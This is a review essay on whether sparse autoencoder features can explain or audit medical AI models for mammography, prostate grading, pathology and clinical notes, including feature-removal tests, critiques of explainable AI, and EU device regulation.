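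Because the explanation takes its words from the patient's own report, it is also unavailable at a first reading, when no report exists yet. Afterwards, the system can only return what the radiologist has already noticed and written down, so it cannot describe a finding that everyone missed. This is a strange limitation for a tool that predicts cancers that have yet to appear. The explanation might still be useful to a second reader or to someone reviewing old cases.

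Ghosh and colleagues illustrate the explanations with selected examples but don't count how often the chosen sentence was right. Editing the mammogram could help test this. If digitally removing the mass lowered the feature's activity, the risk score and the match with the sentence, while changing the brightness did not, a radiologist would have much better grounds for reading that sentence as the reason for the score.

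## The case for sparse features as a check on the model

The weakest step in Mammo-FM's explanations is turning a feature into a sentence that a radiologist can read, and a developer can skip that step. To test whether a breast cancer model relies on the image background, a developer needs a feature that is active on the background and a way to see how the output changes when that feature is removed. A rough name for the feature, such as "something outside the breast", is enough because no clinician will read it.

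On this second view, an SAE is useful because it helps developers find out what a model relies on, test their suspicions and sometimes fix the problems they find. They usually suspect a confounder, a signal that predicts the label in the data but isn't the disease. Blurred slides, ink marks and a hospital's note template can be confounders. A model that relies on one may do well on patients from the hospital that supplied its training data but fail elsewhere.

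The main tool is feature removal, which means setting chosen features to zero and measuring how the model's output changes. Removal can show that the model depends on those features, provided researchers leave the rest of it unchanged. Retraining afterwards tests whether a model can do the job without them, which is useful for repairing a model but is weak evidence about what the original was doing.

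### Ten features in a mammogram model

*Mammo-SAE* (Nakka, 2025) used removal to examine Mammo-CLIP, a model trained on mammograms paired with their reports. The test images came from VinDr-Mammo, which has about 20,000 mammograms from 5,000 patients, labeled for masses and suspicious calcifications (calcium deposits that can be a sign of cancer). A single-layer classifier on top of Mammo-CLIP predicts whether an image contains either finding.

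Nakka's SAE expands the 2,048 numbers for each image patch into 16,384 features. Nakka trained it once, on a version of Mammo-CLIP fine-tuned to detect calcifications, and reused it in every experiment. When the classifier received the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original embedding, its AUC fell by less than 2%, and the fine-tuned models still reached AUCs of 0.979 for calcifications and 0.855 for masses.

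To choose features for the tests, Nakka averaged each feature's activity over all images with the finding and ranked the features from most to least active, then did the same for images without the finding. The keep-only test leaves the top features from both rankings unchanged and sets all the others to zero. In several cases, keeping as few as ten features nearly restored the original AUC. The removal test sets the top features to zero and leaves the rest, and removing more than ten made the AUC drop sharply.

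The keep-only result is striking because a tiny fraction of the dictionary is enough to rank images by whether they contain a calcification. The removal result is harder to interpret. Nakka ranked the features by how active they are, so removing the top ten removes much of the embedding, whatever those features represent. Nakka describes no comparison with removing other features. Ten random features would be too easy a comparison, since most of the 16,384 are inactive in any one image. A fair test would remove ten features that rank lower but are about as active as the chosen ones.

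Nakka also asked whether the top features are active in the right place. For each feature, the test keeps the most active 5% of its heatmap, draws boxes around those areas and scores how well they match the boxes that mark lesions in the dataset. A perfect score is 1. These are the scores for the fine-tuned models, rounded to two decimal places, with the features in order of rank:

| Finding | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
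|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calcification | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Mass | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.14 |

The mass features score higher on average than the calcification features (0.17 against 0.11), and each of the four leading mass features scores higher than the best calcification feature. These numbers don't support Nakka's description of seven of the ten calcification features as strongly active inside the marked regions and the mass features as only weakly aligned with lesions. Nakka discusses example heatmaps, which may not be typical of the dataset. Calcifications are also often tiny, so a box drawn around a whole patch can overlap poorly with the lesion even when the feature is active in the right place. All of the scores are low, and three of the ten mass features score zero.

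Feature 15699 best illustrates the second view. It stays active on a background region in images with and without calcifications, in both the original and the fine-tuned model. Nakka takes this as evidence that the model partly relies on confounding features.

Steady activity across images is a poor sign that a feature is a confounder. Suppose a classifier adds up two features, "calcification" and "background", and raises an alarm when the total exceeds 4. An image with a calcification has activations of 2 and 3, for a total of 5. An image without one has 0 and 3, for a total of 3. The classifier is right both times, and the background feature does not help tell the images apart. If we remove it, the totals become 2 and 0. The AUC is unchanged because the image with the calcification still ranks higher, but the alarm no longer sounds for either image. The classifier needed the background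 feature's 3 points to reach its threshold, but did not use them to decide which patient had a calcification.

An average can hide variation between images, so feature 15699 might still act as a confounder. Removing only that feature and measuring both the AUC and the errors at a fixed threshold would test this directly, but Nakka's published tests remove or keep features in groups.

Kim and colleagues ran a better-controlled test on a model for detecting breast cancer cells in lymph nodes. They ranked features by estimated contribution to the output, then removed them in that order for 1,000 images the model had classified as tumour. As a baseline, they also removed features in random order. Removing the top five features changed the answer to "normal" in more than 80% of the images. The most influential feature was active on sheets of large tumour cells with enlarged nuclei, which a pathologist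 would also look for, so the check was reassuring in this case.

The same method can be useful when there is no expert judgement to compare with. Pathologists can't readily tell from an ordinary slide whether a lung tumour has a mutation in the gene EGFR, but some models can predict it. In one such model, Kim and colleagues found two influential features that were active on tumour cells bulging into the hollow centre of a gland. Across 530 patients, the features' activity correlated with the mutation at 0.19 and 0.33. Even the stronger correlation accounts for only about 11% of the variation, which is far from enough for a usable test. A developer or biologist could still follow up this correlation, but a clinician would have no way to judge whether it was a good explanation.

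### What a prostate grade depends on

Pathologists grade prostate cancer by the shape of its glands. In Gleason pattern 3 the glands are separate and well formed. In pattern 4 they are fused, poorly formed or cribriform (full of holes like a sieve). In pattern 5 the tumour grows in cords or solid groups, sometimes with dead tissue in the middle (comedonecrosis). A grading model that relies on these shapes uses the same evidence as a pathologist.

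Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026), in *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, built a model that let them test this directly. A pathology encoder represents each square of tissue, about 32 micrometres across, with 1,536 numbers. An SAE turns these into 2,048 features, of which about 48 are active on average. A grading network takes all the features as its input and estimates the probability of each Gleason pattern in each square.

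Most researchers name features after training. Zafeiriou and colleagues instead trained the SAE a second time on 812 small tissue samples in which three pathologists had outlined the gland shapes. They added a loss term that rewards features for predicting what fraction of the pathologists marked each square, and a penalty that limits how many features each shape can use. This produced 69 named features in six sets and left the other 1,979 unnamed.

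To test the grading network, Zafeiriou and colleagues set the named features for one pattern to zero and counted how many squares the network still assigned to that pattern. They compared the result with the removal of 20 random sets of unnamed features, each of the same size and active about as often. On 100 test slides, the number of squares assigned to each pattern changed as follows:

| Pattern | Named features removed | Change after removing them | Range for 20 random sets |
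|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | −97.8% | −9.5% to +11.1% |
| 4 | 34 | −54.4% | −8.3% to +11.9% |
| 5 | 20 | −88.0% | −14.9% to +31.1% |

On the full set of 506 slides, removing the named features cut the predictions by 97.6%, 48.7% and 89.9%. If the named features mattered no more than random ones, each named set would have a one in 21 chance of beating all 20 random sets. The size of the gap is more convincing than the ranking. For pattern 4, the named set removed more than half of the predictions, while the most damaging random set removed about a twelfth.

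The random sets are a good control for the possibility that removing *any* 34 features would disrupt the network, but a weaker control for what the features mean. Zafeiriou and colleagues matched the sets on how often the features are active, but not on how strongly. The named features are also concentrated in tumour, where they typically supply 42% of all activity, compared with 12% in other tissue. A random set may include many features for muscle or connective tissue, which nobody would expect to affect a cancer grade. Random sets drawn only from features that are strongly active in tumours would be a tougher test.

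Some other results suggest that the effect is specific to the pattern. Removing the features for well-formed glands almost eliminated pattern 3 predictions but raised pattern 4 predictions by 52%. If these features simply represented tumour in general, removing them should have made the network less likely to predict cancer of any pattern.

### One region, 0.61 lower

Zafeiriou and colleagues show how the test works on a single biopsy. The grading network assigns a high probability of pattern 4 to one region. When they set the 24 cribriform features to zero, leave the other 2,024 unchanged and rerun the network, the probability of pattern 4 in that region falls by 0.61.

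Since a probability must lie between 0 and 1, a drop of 0.61 means it started at 0.61 or above and ended at 0.39 or below. If it started at 0.90, for example, it ended at 0.29. Without the cribriform features, the network's other features therefore provided much weaker support for pattern 4 in this region.

A pathologist could then check whether the glands in the region are full of holes. If they are, the network has used a feature that fits the tissue. If not, the developer has found a mistake worth investigating. The 0.61 would be the same either way, because removing the feature doesn't test whether its name is accurate.

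This example was also hand-picked. Over the whole test set, removing the cribriform features eliminates 32% of pattern 4 predictions. About two-thirds of the predictions therefore don't need those features, which is reasonable because pattern 4 includes other kinds of gland. Removing the features for poorly formed and fused glands eliminates 33%. Removing both sets eliminates 49%, less than the sum of 65%, partly because the sets share some features.

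The overlap is a bigger problem in pattern 5. Removing the five features named after comedonecrosis eliminates 65% of pattern 5 predictions, which shows that the network uses those features. Their name is misleading about why, because only one of the five is more closely associated with comedonecrosis than with any other shape, and most also belong to the set for cords. The result therefore doesn't establish that the network depends heavily on dead tissue. The pathologists often marked these shapes in the same places, so training provided little basis for telling them apart.

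### The 1,979 features without names

Removing every feature named after a pattern 4 shape leaves half of the pattern 4 predictions unchanged. Zafeiriou and colleagues point out that pattern 4 is the broadest of the three and that one of its gland shapes was too rare in the data to get its own set. The unnamed features presumably contain some of this missing evidence. They could also contain confounders, and the removal test can't distinguish the two.

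The 69 named features make up 3.4% of the dictionary but account for roughly 40% of the grading network's input on squares it assigns to a Gleason pattern, after weighting each feature by how strongly the network's first layer responds to it. The unnamed features account for the other 60% or so. Nakka's keep-only test could show how much the network relies on them. If the network graded nearly as well with only the named features, the unnamed ones would matter much less than their share of the input suggests.

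A developer should care because the model's grade can change with the scanner. Zafeiriou and colleagues compared the model's grades with those of pathologists on 323 biopsies, each scanned on three different scanners. Agreement was noticeably lower on the Hamamatsu scanner. In one case, all three pathologists put the biopsy in the highest grade group. The model did too when it received the image from either of the other scanners, but it chose the next group down for the Hamamatsu image of the same tissue. The named features also made up a smaller share of the activity in tumours on the Hamamatsu images (31%) than on the others (38%).

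Zafeiriou and colleagues think this problem arises before the SAE, in the encoder, because a grading network without an SAE was affected in more of their comparisons. Wherever it arises, six maps of gland shapes can't show a scanner effect that is in the unnamed features. Someone would have to test for it, as Witte and colleagues did by training a classifier to tell two scanners apart.

The second round of training also limits what we can learn about the original encoder from the named features. If an SAE trained without labels found a feature for "cribriform glands", that would be evidence that the encoder already represented them as a separate direction. Here the training pushed certain features towards the pathologists' outlines, so the match is partly a result of that training. The removal results are still valid for the finished grading model, because its network takes those features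 as input, but they don't show that another model built on the same encoder grades prostate cancer in the same way.

There are good reasons to accept this limitation. The cribriform features also identified cribriform glands with an AUC of 0.849 in biopsies from another hospital, whose labels the team had not used in training. Five of the six maps kept almost the same accuracy over seven training runs, although SAEs often learn different features each time. On the main test set, the grading model's overlap with the reference outlines was only slightly lower with the SAE, at 0.728 compared with 0.742 for a matched network that used the embeddings directly. On the other hospital's biopsies, the SAE model did better than that network for patterns 4 and 5.

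But training an SAE on the concepts on a pathologist's list is most useful for answering questions about those concepts. Unexpected features matter at least as much for a safety check, and this training doesn't make them easier to find.

### Removing signals that should not matter

Several groups have gone beyond testing and tried to improve a model by removing its confounders. They all trained the prediction model after the removal, so their results show whether a model can work without certain features.

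Witte and colleagues chose the features automatically. Removing the ones that best identified a scanner improved their relapse predictions only slightly. On unfamiliar images, average performance passed that of the plain embedding only once they had removed 3,000 of the 3,840 features, and it was highest with 3,500 removed.

The unfamiliar images included samples from another part of the prostate, very thin and very thick slices, and tissue stained for about ten times as long as usual. With 3,500 features removed, predictions improved by one to two and a half points on three of these groups compared with the plain embedding. On the thin slices, they got worse, falling from 60.5% to 58.6%. Removing the difference between two scanners therefore helped with some other changes in the image, but not all of them.

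Witte and colleagues found that many of the scanner features were active on the same areas of tissue in both scans. This suggests that the features reflect tissue as well as the scanner, and that removing them discards some useful information. The improvement may also have come from using a much simpler classifier, with 340 inputs instead of 3,840, since simpler classifiers sometimes transfer better to new data. When measuring how images cluster by scanner, Witte and colleagues also tried removing features at random, which had little effect until they removed about 1,000. The same comparison for the relapse predictions would show whether it mattered *which* 3,500 features they removed.

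Sun, van Midden and colleagues (2025), in *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification*, left the choice to people. Their model, ProtoMIL, detects cancer in slides of lymph nodes and prostate tissue. It adds up the contributions of SAE features to reach its answer, so a user can see how much each one matters. The SAE had room for 2,048 features, but only 74 were ever active across 7.7 million patches of tissue, few enough for a person to look at every one.

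Sun and colleagues linked five of the 74 features to artefacts. On the prostate slides, three of the ten features that contributed most had no diagnostic value and reflected blurred images or tissue edges. The researchers set the artefact features and other irrelevant features to zero and retrained the model. On the lymph node slides, accuracy rose from 90.7% to 92.6%, while AUC fell from 0.918 to 0.913. On the prostate slides, accuracy stayed at 91.6% and AUC fell from 0.970 to 0.964.

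The model did about as well without the confounders as with them. This is useful because it removes a reason to keep them, but it doesn't show that the new model is more reliable. The test slides came from the same collections as the training slides, so if blur happened to correlate with cancer in the training slides, it probably did in the test slides too, and a model that relied on blur would not score worse. A better test would use slides in which blur and diagnosis are uncorrelated.

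Sun and colleagues report that the deleted features no longer affect the predictions, which must be true because the model now receives zero for each of them. Blur may still affect the predictions, because a blurred patch may also change the activity of features for cell nuclei or gland edges, which are still in the model.

### Artefacts in clinical notes

Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, tried a similar repair on models that read text. The models used hospital discharge notes to predict whether patients who had been in intensive care would die within 30 days of leaving. Fewer than 4% of the patients died in that period. A model might, for instance, base its prediction on the note's layout if sicker patients tend to have longer lists.

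Their method, CAST, puts an SAE inside a small language model. A larger language model reads the ten passages that activate each feature most and checks whether the feature reflects a formatting artefact, such as a line break, or one of the placeholders that replace private information. It does this three times. Mu and Chen remove a feature only if it is labelled an artefact and unrelated to death all three times. About half of the features labelled an artefact at least once met this standard.

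CAST then subtracts the features' contributions from the model's internal activity h:

h̃ = h − (sum of zⱼdⱼ over all artefact features j)

As before, zⱼ is the activation of feature j and dⱼ is its direction. The model's later layers train on h̃ instead of h. Mu and Chen also tested a simpler remedy, deleting the visible artefacts from the notes before training. The table gives the AUC for two language models, ClinicalBERT and Clinical-Longformer, with the SAE at two layers. CAST's results are for its TopK version.

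| Model and layer | Ordinary training | Artefacts deleted from notes | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, layer 11 | 0.832 | 0.855 | 0.858 |
| ClinicalBERT, layer 8 | 0.825 | 0.823 | 0.843 |
| Clinical-Longformer, layer 11 | 0.867 | 0.857 | 0.874 |
| Clinical-Longformer, layer 8 | 0.856 | 0.837 | 0.852 |

CAST beats ordinary training in three of the four cases, by more than the choice of test patients would easily explain. It also does better than deleting the artefacts, although in the top row deletion alone provides almost all of the benefit. But each result comes from a single training run, so some of the differences could be due to chance. The area under the precision–recall curve is often a more informative measure when an outcome is rare, and none of CAST's improvements on it were statistically clear.

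The most persuasive result comes from a control experiment in which Mu and Chen removed equal numbers of artefact features and mortality-related features from ClinicalBERT. Removing the artefact features improved the predictions, while removing the mortality-related features made them worse. If CAST worked simply by giving the model less information to overfit, the two removals should have had similar effects.

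Mu and Chen worried mainly that models fail when a hospital starts using them in new conditions. They also tested CAST on an older set of notes, but they say this doesn't test such a change because both sets came from the same hospital. They also acknowledge that clinicians have not yet checked the labels, and that some apparent artefacts may carry real information about patients.

After the repair, Mu and Chen estimated how much each remaining feature affected the predictions. Most of the strongest ones make medical sense. "Palliative care" raises the predicted risk of death, and "independent ambulation" (walking without help) lowers it. But in one version of CAST, a feature named "discharge mentions" lowers the predicted risk almost as much as walking does. This might reflect patients who were well enough to go home, or how the hospital writes its notes. An audit alone can't determine which,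 but it gives the developers a specific question to investigate, which is what supporters of the second view hope an SAE will do.

### What removal can prove

If researchers change only a set of features and the output changes, the output depended on those features, regardless of how those features are labeled. This conclusion applies only to the model and images tested. An unchanged output is much harder to interpret, because the model may still be using the same information from somewhere else.

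Suppose a model raises an alarm whenever either of two features is active, and both respond to the same scanner. Removing either one changes nothing, because the other still triggers the alarm. A developer who tests the features one at a time would conclude that the scanner doesn't matter. Removing both would reveal the problem, but an SAE with 2,048 features has more than two million pairs, and the signal may be spread over more than two features. Developers therefore need some idea beforehand of which features to test together.

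Retraining makes this problem worse because the model can learn the same signal from the remaining features. This could be why Witte and colleagues had to remove so much of the dictionary before predictions on unfamiliar images improved.

The SAE also fails to reconstruct part of the embedding, and how researchers handle that part affects what the test can prove. Nakka's comparison gives the classifier only the reconstruction, so the results describe a slightly altered model. Even a very good reconstruction can change some answers. In *TRAIL-UKB* (2026), a study of a model that predicts diagnoses from patients' medical histories, the SAEs captured more than 99.7% of the variation in the model's activity, but using the reconstruction still changed 1.4% of the model's top predictions at one layer and 1.9% at another.

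Mu and Chen keep the unexplained part because it might contain medical information that the SAE has missed. But it might also contain artefacts, which then pass through unchanged. Zafeiriou and colleagues avoid both problems by giving the grading network only the SAE's features as input. Nothing can bypass the features, so removing one removes it completely. This works only for a model built around an SAE from the start, so a hospital that wants to check a grading model it already uses would need one of the other methods.

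Removing features can also give the model an input unlike anything in its training. Real tissue with no well-formed glands has something else in their place, such as fused glands or healthy tissue. Setting the features for well-formed glands to zero leaves the other features unchanged, which may be a combination no slide would produce. The 52% rise in pattern 4 predictions might mean that the network weighs evidence for pattern 3 against evidence for pattern 4, or it might be an arbitrary reaction to a strange input.

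Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues (2026), in *SCALE*, address this by turning the altered features back into an image. They increase a feature, use an image generator to draw tissue that matches the new embedding, and give the same prediction model this picture instead of the edited embedding. In blinded comparisons, pathologists judged SCALE's images more plausible than those from other methods 91.7% of the time.

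The amount of tissue that Qin and colleagues had to change varied widely. Editing about 1% of a prostate slide was enough to move the model's prediction from pattern 4 to pattern 5 with more than 90% probability. For head and neck cancers, they had to edit half the slide before the model switched from "HPV-negative" to "HPV-positive" (HPV is a virus that causes some of these cancers). Such experiments show what would change a model's answer, which may differ from what led to the original answer. The generator may also add things that usually appear alongside the feature, as it might have done when the SAE-Rad team edited X-rays.

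Finally, removing a feature can expose a confounder only if some of the test images activate that feature. If every slide in the test set is in focus, removing a blur feature will have no effect, and the model may still fail on blurred slides. Researchers can look for some hidden weaknesses by creating difficult inputs. According to Zafeiriou and colleagues, *Mechanistic interventions for explainable digital pathology uncovers adversarial vulnerabilities* (Patra and colleagues, 2026) combines SAEs with activation patching, which means copying internal activity from one run of a model into another, to find what makes pathology models vulnerable to adversarial images. These images have small changes designed to produce a wrong answer, so a set of ordinary slides is unlikely to include any.

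## The case for clinical trials or simpler models instead

Some critics of explainable AI think explanations shouldn't count at all when a regulator approves a model or a doctor decides whether to trust it. They would rely on clinical trials, or replace opaque models with ones people can read directly. Most of their arguments date from 2018 to 2021, when explaining a medical model usually meant drawing a heatmap or fitting a simpler model to its outputs. SAEs work differently, so not all of the arguments apply to them.

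### An explanation as a second model

*Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes interpretable AI from explainable AI. An interpretable model makes its predictions with a function that a person can follow with reasonable effort, such as a weighted sum or a short decision tree. An explainable system makes its predictions with a black box, a model too complicated to follow, and adds a simpler model built to reproduce the black box's outputs. The reasons doctors read come from the simpler model.

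A simple model built to explain a black box can't match it perfectly, because if it did, nobody would need both. It is also trained on the black box's outputs rather than on how the black box produced them, so its explanations may not reflect how the black box works. Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding", where doctors think they understand the model better but don't. They add that changing a few pixels can produce a very different explanation. After a mistake, an investigator might have to combine partial explanations of several black boxes inside one device, which could hide the cause.

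The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin had already made a similar argument in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Her example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores and found that race helped predict them even after accounting for age and criminal history, so they accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use age and criminal history in a more complicated way than the journalists' model allowed, without using race at all. A simple model can reproduce another model's outputs well while relying on a factor that the other model never used.

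Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021 that current explanation methods cannot justify a decision about a single patient. Part of the reason is Rudin's point that an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one patient in ten, and the doctor doesn't know which one. Even a faithful explanation doesn't show that the output is correct. For example, a model may classify a mass as malignant because of its ragged edge when the mass is benign.

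### Which objections apply to SAEs

An SAE learns from the model's internal activity, and removing a feature tests the model itself, so the objection that an explanation only imitates outputs doesn't apply to SAEs. *The AI/ML Wars* (2022), a blog post about this debate, reports critics' complaint that explanations do not reveal the elements of the black box. An SAE reveals some of them, although imperfectly.

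But naming a feature can reintroduce the COMPAS problem. The journalists' model may have used race in place of factors that correlate with it. A language model makes the same kind of substitution if it labels a feature "inflammation" when the feature responds to scanner tint, and removing the feature won't reveal the error.

Rudin also writes that explanations "must be wrong", because a perfect one would equal the original model and make it unnecessary. This reasoning applies to explanations that turn inputs into outputs, as the journalists' model did. An SAE only rewrites the activity at one point in the network, so even if it made no errors, a hospital would still need the image encoder before that point and the layers after it. A perfect SAE is therefore possible in principle, although real ones, such as SAE-Rad's, leave something out.

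The objection that explanations are unstable applies more to some types of SAE than to others. In a ReLU SAE, a tiny change in the embedding changes each activation only slightly, but in a TopK SAE, activations can jump. With k = 1 and activations of 0.51 for "mass" and 0.50 for "scar", a tiny change that reverses their order changes the explanation from "mass" to "scar". A screen that lists only the most active features can have this problem with any SAE. Whichever SAE is used, the encoder can still turn a small change in pixels into a large change in the embedding.

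The worry about investigating mistakes applies fully to SAE-Rad. To find the source of a false statement in one of its reports, an investigator would have to check the encoder, the SAE, the feature's name and the language model that wrote the paragraph.

Babic and colleagues make an exception for researchers who use approximate explanations to generate hypotheses and improve a system. Developers who use an SAE to look for confounders are doing much the same thing. Babic and colleagues mainly criticize a rule that would require explanations before a company could sell a device.

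### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Babic and colleagues compare medical AI to prescription drugs. Many physicians know little about the trials behind a drug, but they trust it because the regulator approved it and other experts have examined it. Medical ethicists had earlier made a stronger version of this argument, pointing out that nobody knows much about why some treatments work.

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century without knowing how it worked, and it is still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood. Convincing theories have also misled doctors. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies for decades because they believed taking out more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until trials showed smaller operations worked just as well. Beta-carotene seemed likely to prevent cancer, but in a large trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who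 took it with a form of vitamin A developed more lung cancer than those who took neither.

The argument is that if good trials are enough to approve lithium, they should be enough to approve a model. Requiring a readable model that finds fewer cancers would harm the patients whose cancers it missed. Regulators should instead measure how patients fare when doctors use the model, and approve it only for the tasks the trials covered.

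The history of medicine is a good reason to be wary of feature names too. An explanation such as "the model chose pattern 4 because of cribriform glands" is a plausible theory about a mechanism, like the theory behind radical mastectomy, and it needs testing.

The comparison with drugs works less well when a model moves to another hospital. An aspirin tablet is the same everywhere, although patients differ. A model's input depends on the local scanners, staining and working habits, so a trial at one hospital tests the model and that hospital's equipment together.

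### What a trial can miss

*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, describes models that performed well for the wrong reasons. Some models for detecting a collapsed lung relied on the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. Mammography models trained on images from one manufacturer's machines learned their particular appearance and did worse on images from other machines.

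A trial could miss a model's reliance on chest drains to detect collapsed lungs. Suppose 80 of 100 trial patients with a collapsed lung already have a drain, and the model detects 95% of these patients but only 40% of the other 20. It would find 76 + 8 = 84 of the 100 patients in the trial, but only 40 of 100 in an emergency department where nobody has a drain yet.

Supporters of trials can fairly answer that this trial enrolled the wrong patients, since a model is most useful before anyone has treated the lung. But to design a better trial, someone has to notice that the model may be relying on chest drains. A feature that is active on the drains could alert the developers to this before the trial begins.

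Early warning also matters when a model has learned a real pattern. Models that predict death from pneumonia have learned that patients with asthma are *less* likely to die. Hospitals often send these patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment lowers their risk. The prediction is accurate under current care, but using it to decide who can go home would be dangerous.

Defenders of trials say a hospital should test a model for the exact decision it will inform. A trial of sending patients home would probably expose the problem, but perhaps only after some patients with asthma went without treatment they needed. Developers who can see how the model uses asthma can deal with the problem before enrolling anyone.

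Rudin accepts part of this reply, namely that an explanation can help find faults. In another case, a neural network for detecting pneumonia had picked up on the word "portable" on X-rays, which identified the type of machine. Rudin writes that with an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", the problem would never have gone unnoticed. That is too optimistic, because the developers would still have had to examine images with the word on them and understand what they saw.

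Evan Hackstadt, a student intern at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, restates the critics' case in *Beyond Explainability: The Ethical Imperative for Validated and Interpretable Clinical AI* (2026). Hackstadt puts rigorous validation first and interpretable models second, and would use after-the-fact explanations only to audit a whole model, never to explain one prediction to a patient. Developers could still use SAEs under this approach, but clinicians would not use them with patients.

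One of Hackstadt's examples is a commercial model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A 2021 investigation found that it performed worse than the company had claimed and relied on signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis, such as an order for a diagnostic test. The case supports both methods, because measuring performance revealed the shortfall and knowing what the model relied on explained why its alerts would often come too late to help.

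*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the Hastings Center Report, argues for showing explanations to clinicians because even approximate ones can improve users' working knowledge of a system, make clinicians and AI more accurate together, and help clinicians justify their decisions. Testing the claim about accuracy requires experiments with clinicians, and the claim about justification is harder to accept when nobody has checked that the explanation is faithful. Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026) point out in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* that a persuasive explanation may still provide little evidence that a prediction is dependable.

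### Models that people can read directly

Rudin proposes using a readable model from the start. She calls it a myth that such models are less accurate, at least for tables of meaningful measurements. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but an algorithm called CORELS produced three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences that predict arrests about equally well on data from one Florida county. In a project on electrical failures in New York, Rudin's team found that the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped more, because it helped the team find errors in the data.

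Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to expect readable models to exist. A limited dataset usually fits many different models about equally well. The more varied these models are, the more likely at least one is simple enough to read. Rudin admits that such a model may be hard to find. She proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs as well, or at least making companies report how well readable models do.

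Images are harder to explain with simple rules, because a rule about a few pixels would mean nothing to a radiologist. Rudin's group built prototype networks, which compare parts of a new image with parts of training images. To identify a bird, the network might match the bird's head and throat to those of known sparrows and add up the similarities. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were built from. But the network also learns how to measure similarity, so two patches of tissue could match because of their cells or because of their tint, and the user would see the same pair of pictures in both cases.

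Babic and colleagues agree that simple models often match complex ones on structured data, but think that requiring simple models for images would mean giving up deep learning and its accuracy. They would accept that loss when fairness requires open rules, for instance when a hospital has too few dialysis machines and must choose who gets one. The 2026 radiology review describes the supposed trade-off between simplicity and accuracy as increasingly contested.

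### Terms first, grade second

GleasonXAI, a model for grading prostate cancer, is an example of a more readable image model. In *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer*, Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues (2025) trained a network to label each part of an image with a pathologist's term, such as "poorly formed glands" or "solid groups of tumour cells". Each term belongs to one Gleason pattern, so the grade can be worked out from a fixed table.

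The team recruited 54 pathologists from ten countries, and three of them marked the terms on each of 1,015 tissue samples. The pathologists often disagreed, so the network learned to predict how their opinions were divided. If two labelled a spot as poorly formed glands and the third chose compressed glands, the target was two-thirds poorly formed glands and one-third compressed glands.

When Mittmann and colleagues compared the predicted Gleason patterns with the pathologists' outlines, GleasonXAI scored 0.713, where 1 is perfect overlap. Networks trained to predict the patterns directly scored 0.691. With only three training runs of each, it is safer to conclude that using the terms did not reduce accuracy than that using them improved it. The comparison also does not show how GleasonXAI would perform against a grading model built on a large pathology foundation model.

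The good result depended on keeping the disagreements. In another comparison, which gave every pattern equal weight, networks that learned the terms from divided opinions scored 0.625, compared with 0.168 for those that learned from majority votes.

GleasonXAI performed poorly on the rarest terms. It never confidently predicted comedonecrosis, dead tissue that matters for judging a patient's risk, as the most likely answer. Pathologists' agreement about whether comedonecrosis was present ranged from −0.05 in one group of three to 0.85 in another, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A model trained to use pathologists' terms learns their disagreements about what the terms mean. Zafeiriou and colleagues, who trained their SAE on GleasonXAI's annotations, also failed to separate comedonecrosis from other shapes.

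GleasonXAI is only partly interpretable. The table that turns terms into grades is easy to read, but a deep neural network still turns pixels into terms. If scanner tint makes that network wrongly output "poorly formed glands", the grade will follow from an incorrect term. A pathologist can at least look for the glands. The grade depends only on the terms, whereas Zafeiriou and colleagues' grading network also used unnamed features.

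GleasonXAI was possible because pathologists already had a vocabulary for grading prostate cancer and enough of them were willing to apply it to the images. Nobody has a comparable vocabulary for the shapes that indicate an EGFR mutation, or for the signs in a normal-looking mammogram that a woman will develop cancer in five years. A developer could still use an SAE to look for confounders in a model that makes these predictions, but a hospital would need a trial to know whether to rely on the model.

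## What medical-device and AI law asks for

Neither the European Union nor the United States has a general rule that makes explanations a condition for selling a medical AI device. Babic and colleagues argued against such a rule, but papers on explainable medical AI often assume that one already exists, particularly in Europe, and offer their method as a way to comply with it. Both jurisdictions instead have narrower duties, some about the information in manuals for hospitals and others about the information in test reports for regulators. Several of the best-known duties don't yet apply to medical devices or never will.

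Suppose a company sells hospitals software that reads mammograms and gives each patient a cancer risk score between 0 and 1. The company could show clinicians a panel of named SAE features next to the score. Or it could keep the SAE in-house, use it to look for confounders, and include the results in the file it prepares for the regulator. Whether either use would help the company comply depends on the wording of each rule.

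### When medical software counts as high-risk

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses that make a system high-risk, such as filtering job applications or scoring people's credit. Annex I lists product safety laws, including the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) and the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR). An AI product covered by one of these laws is also high-risk if that law requires an independent organisation, called a notified body, to assess it before sale.

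Most diagnostic software meets this condition. The MDR covers software that reads X-rays and mammograms, while the IVDR usually covers pathology software, which examines samples taken from the body. Generally, only products in the lowest risk classes can go on sale without a notified body, and software that helps diagnose cancer is rarely among them. National device regulators and the EU's AI Board explained how the laws fit together in *MDCG 2025-6*, a set of questions and answers from June 2025. It helps identify which devices are high-risk, but it isn't binding and its timetable is out of date.

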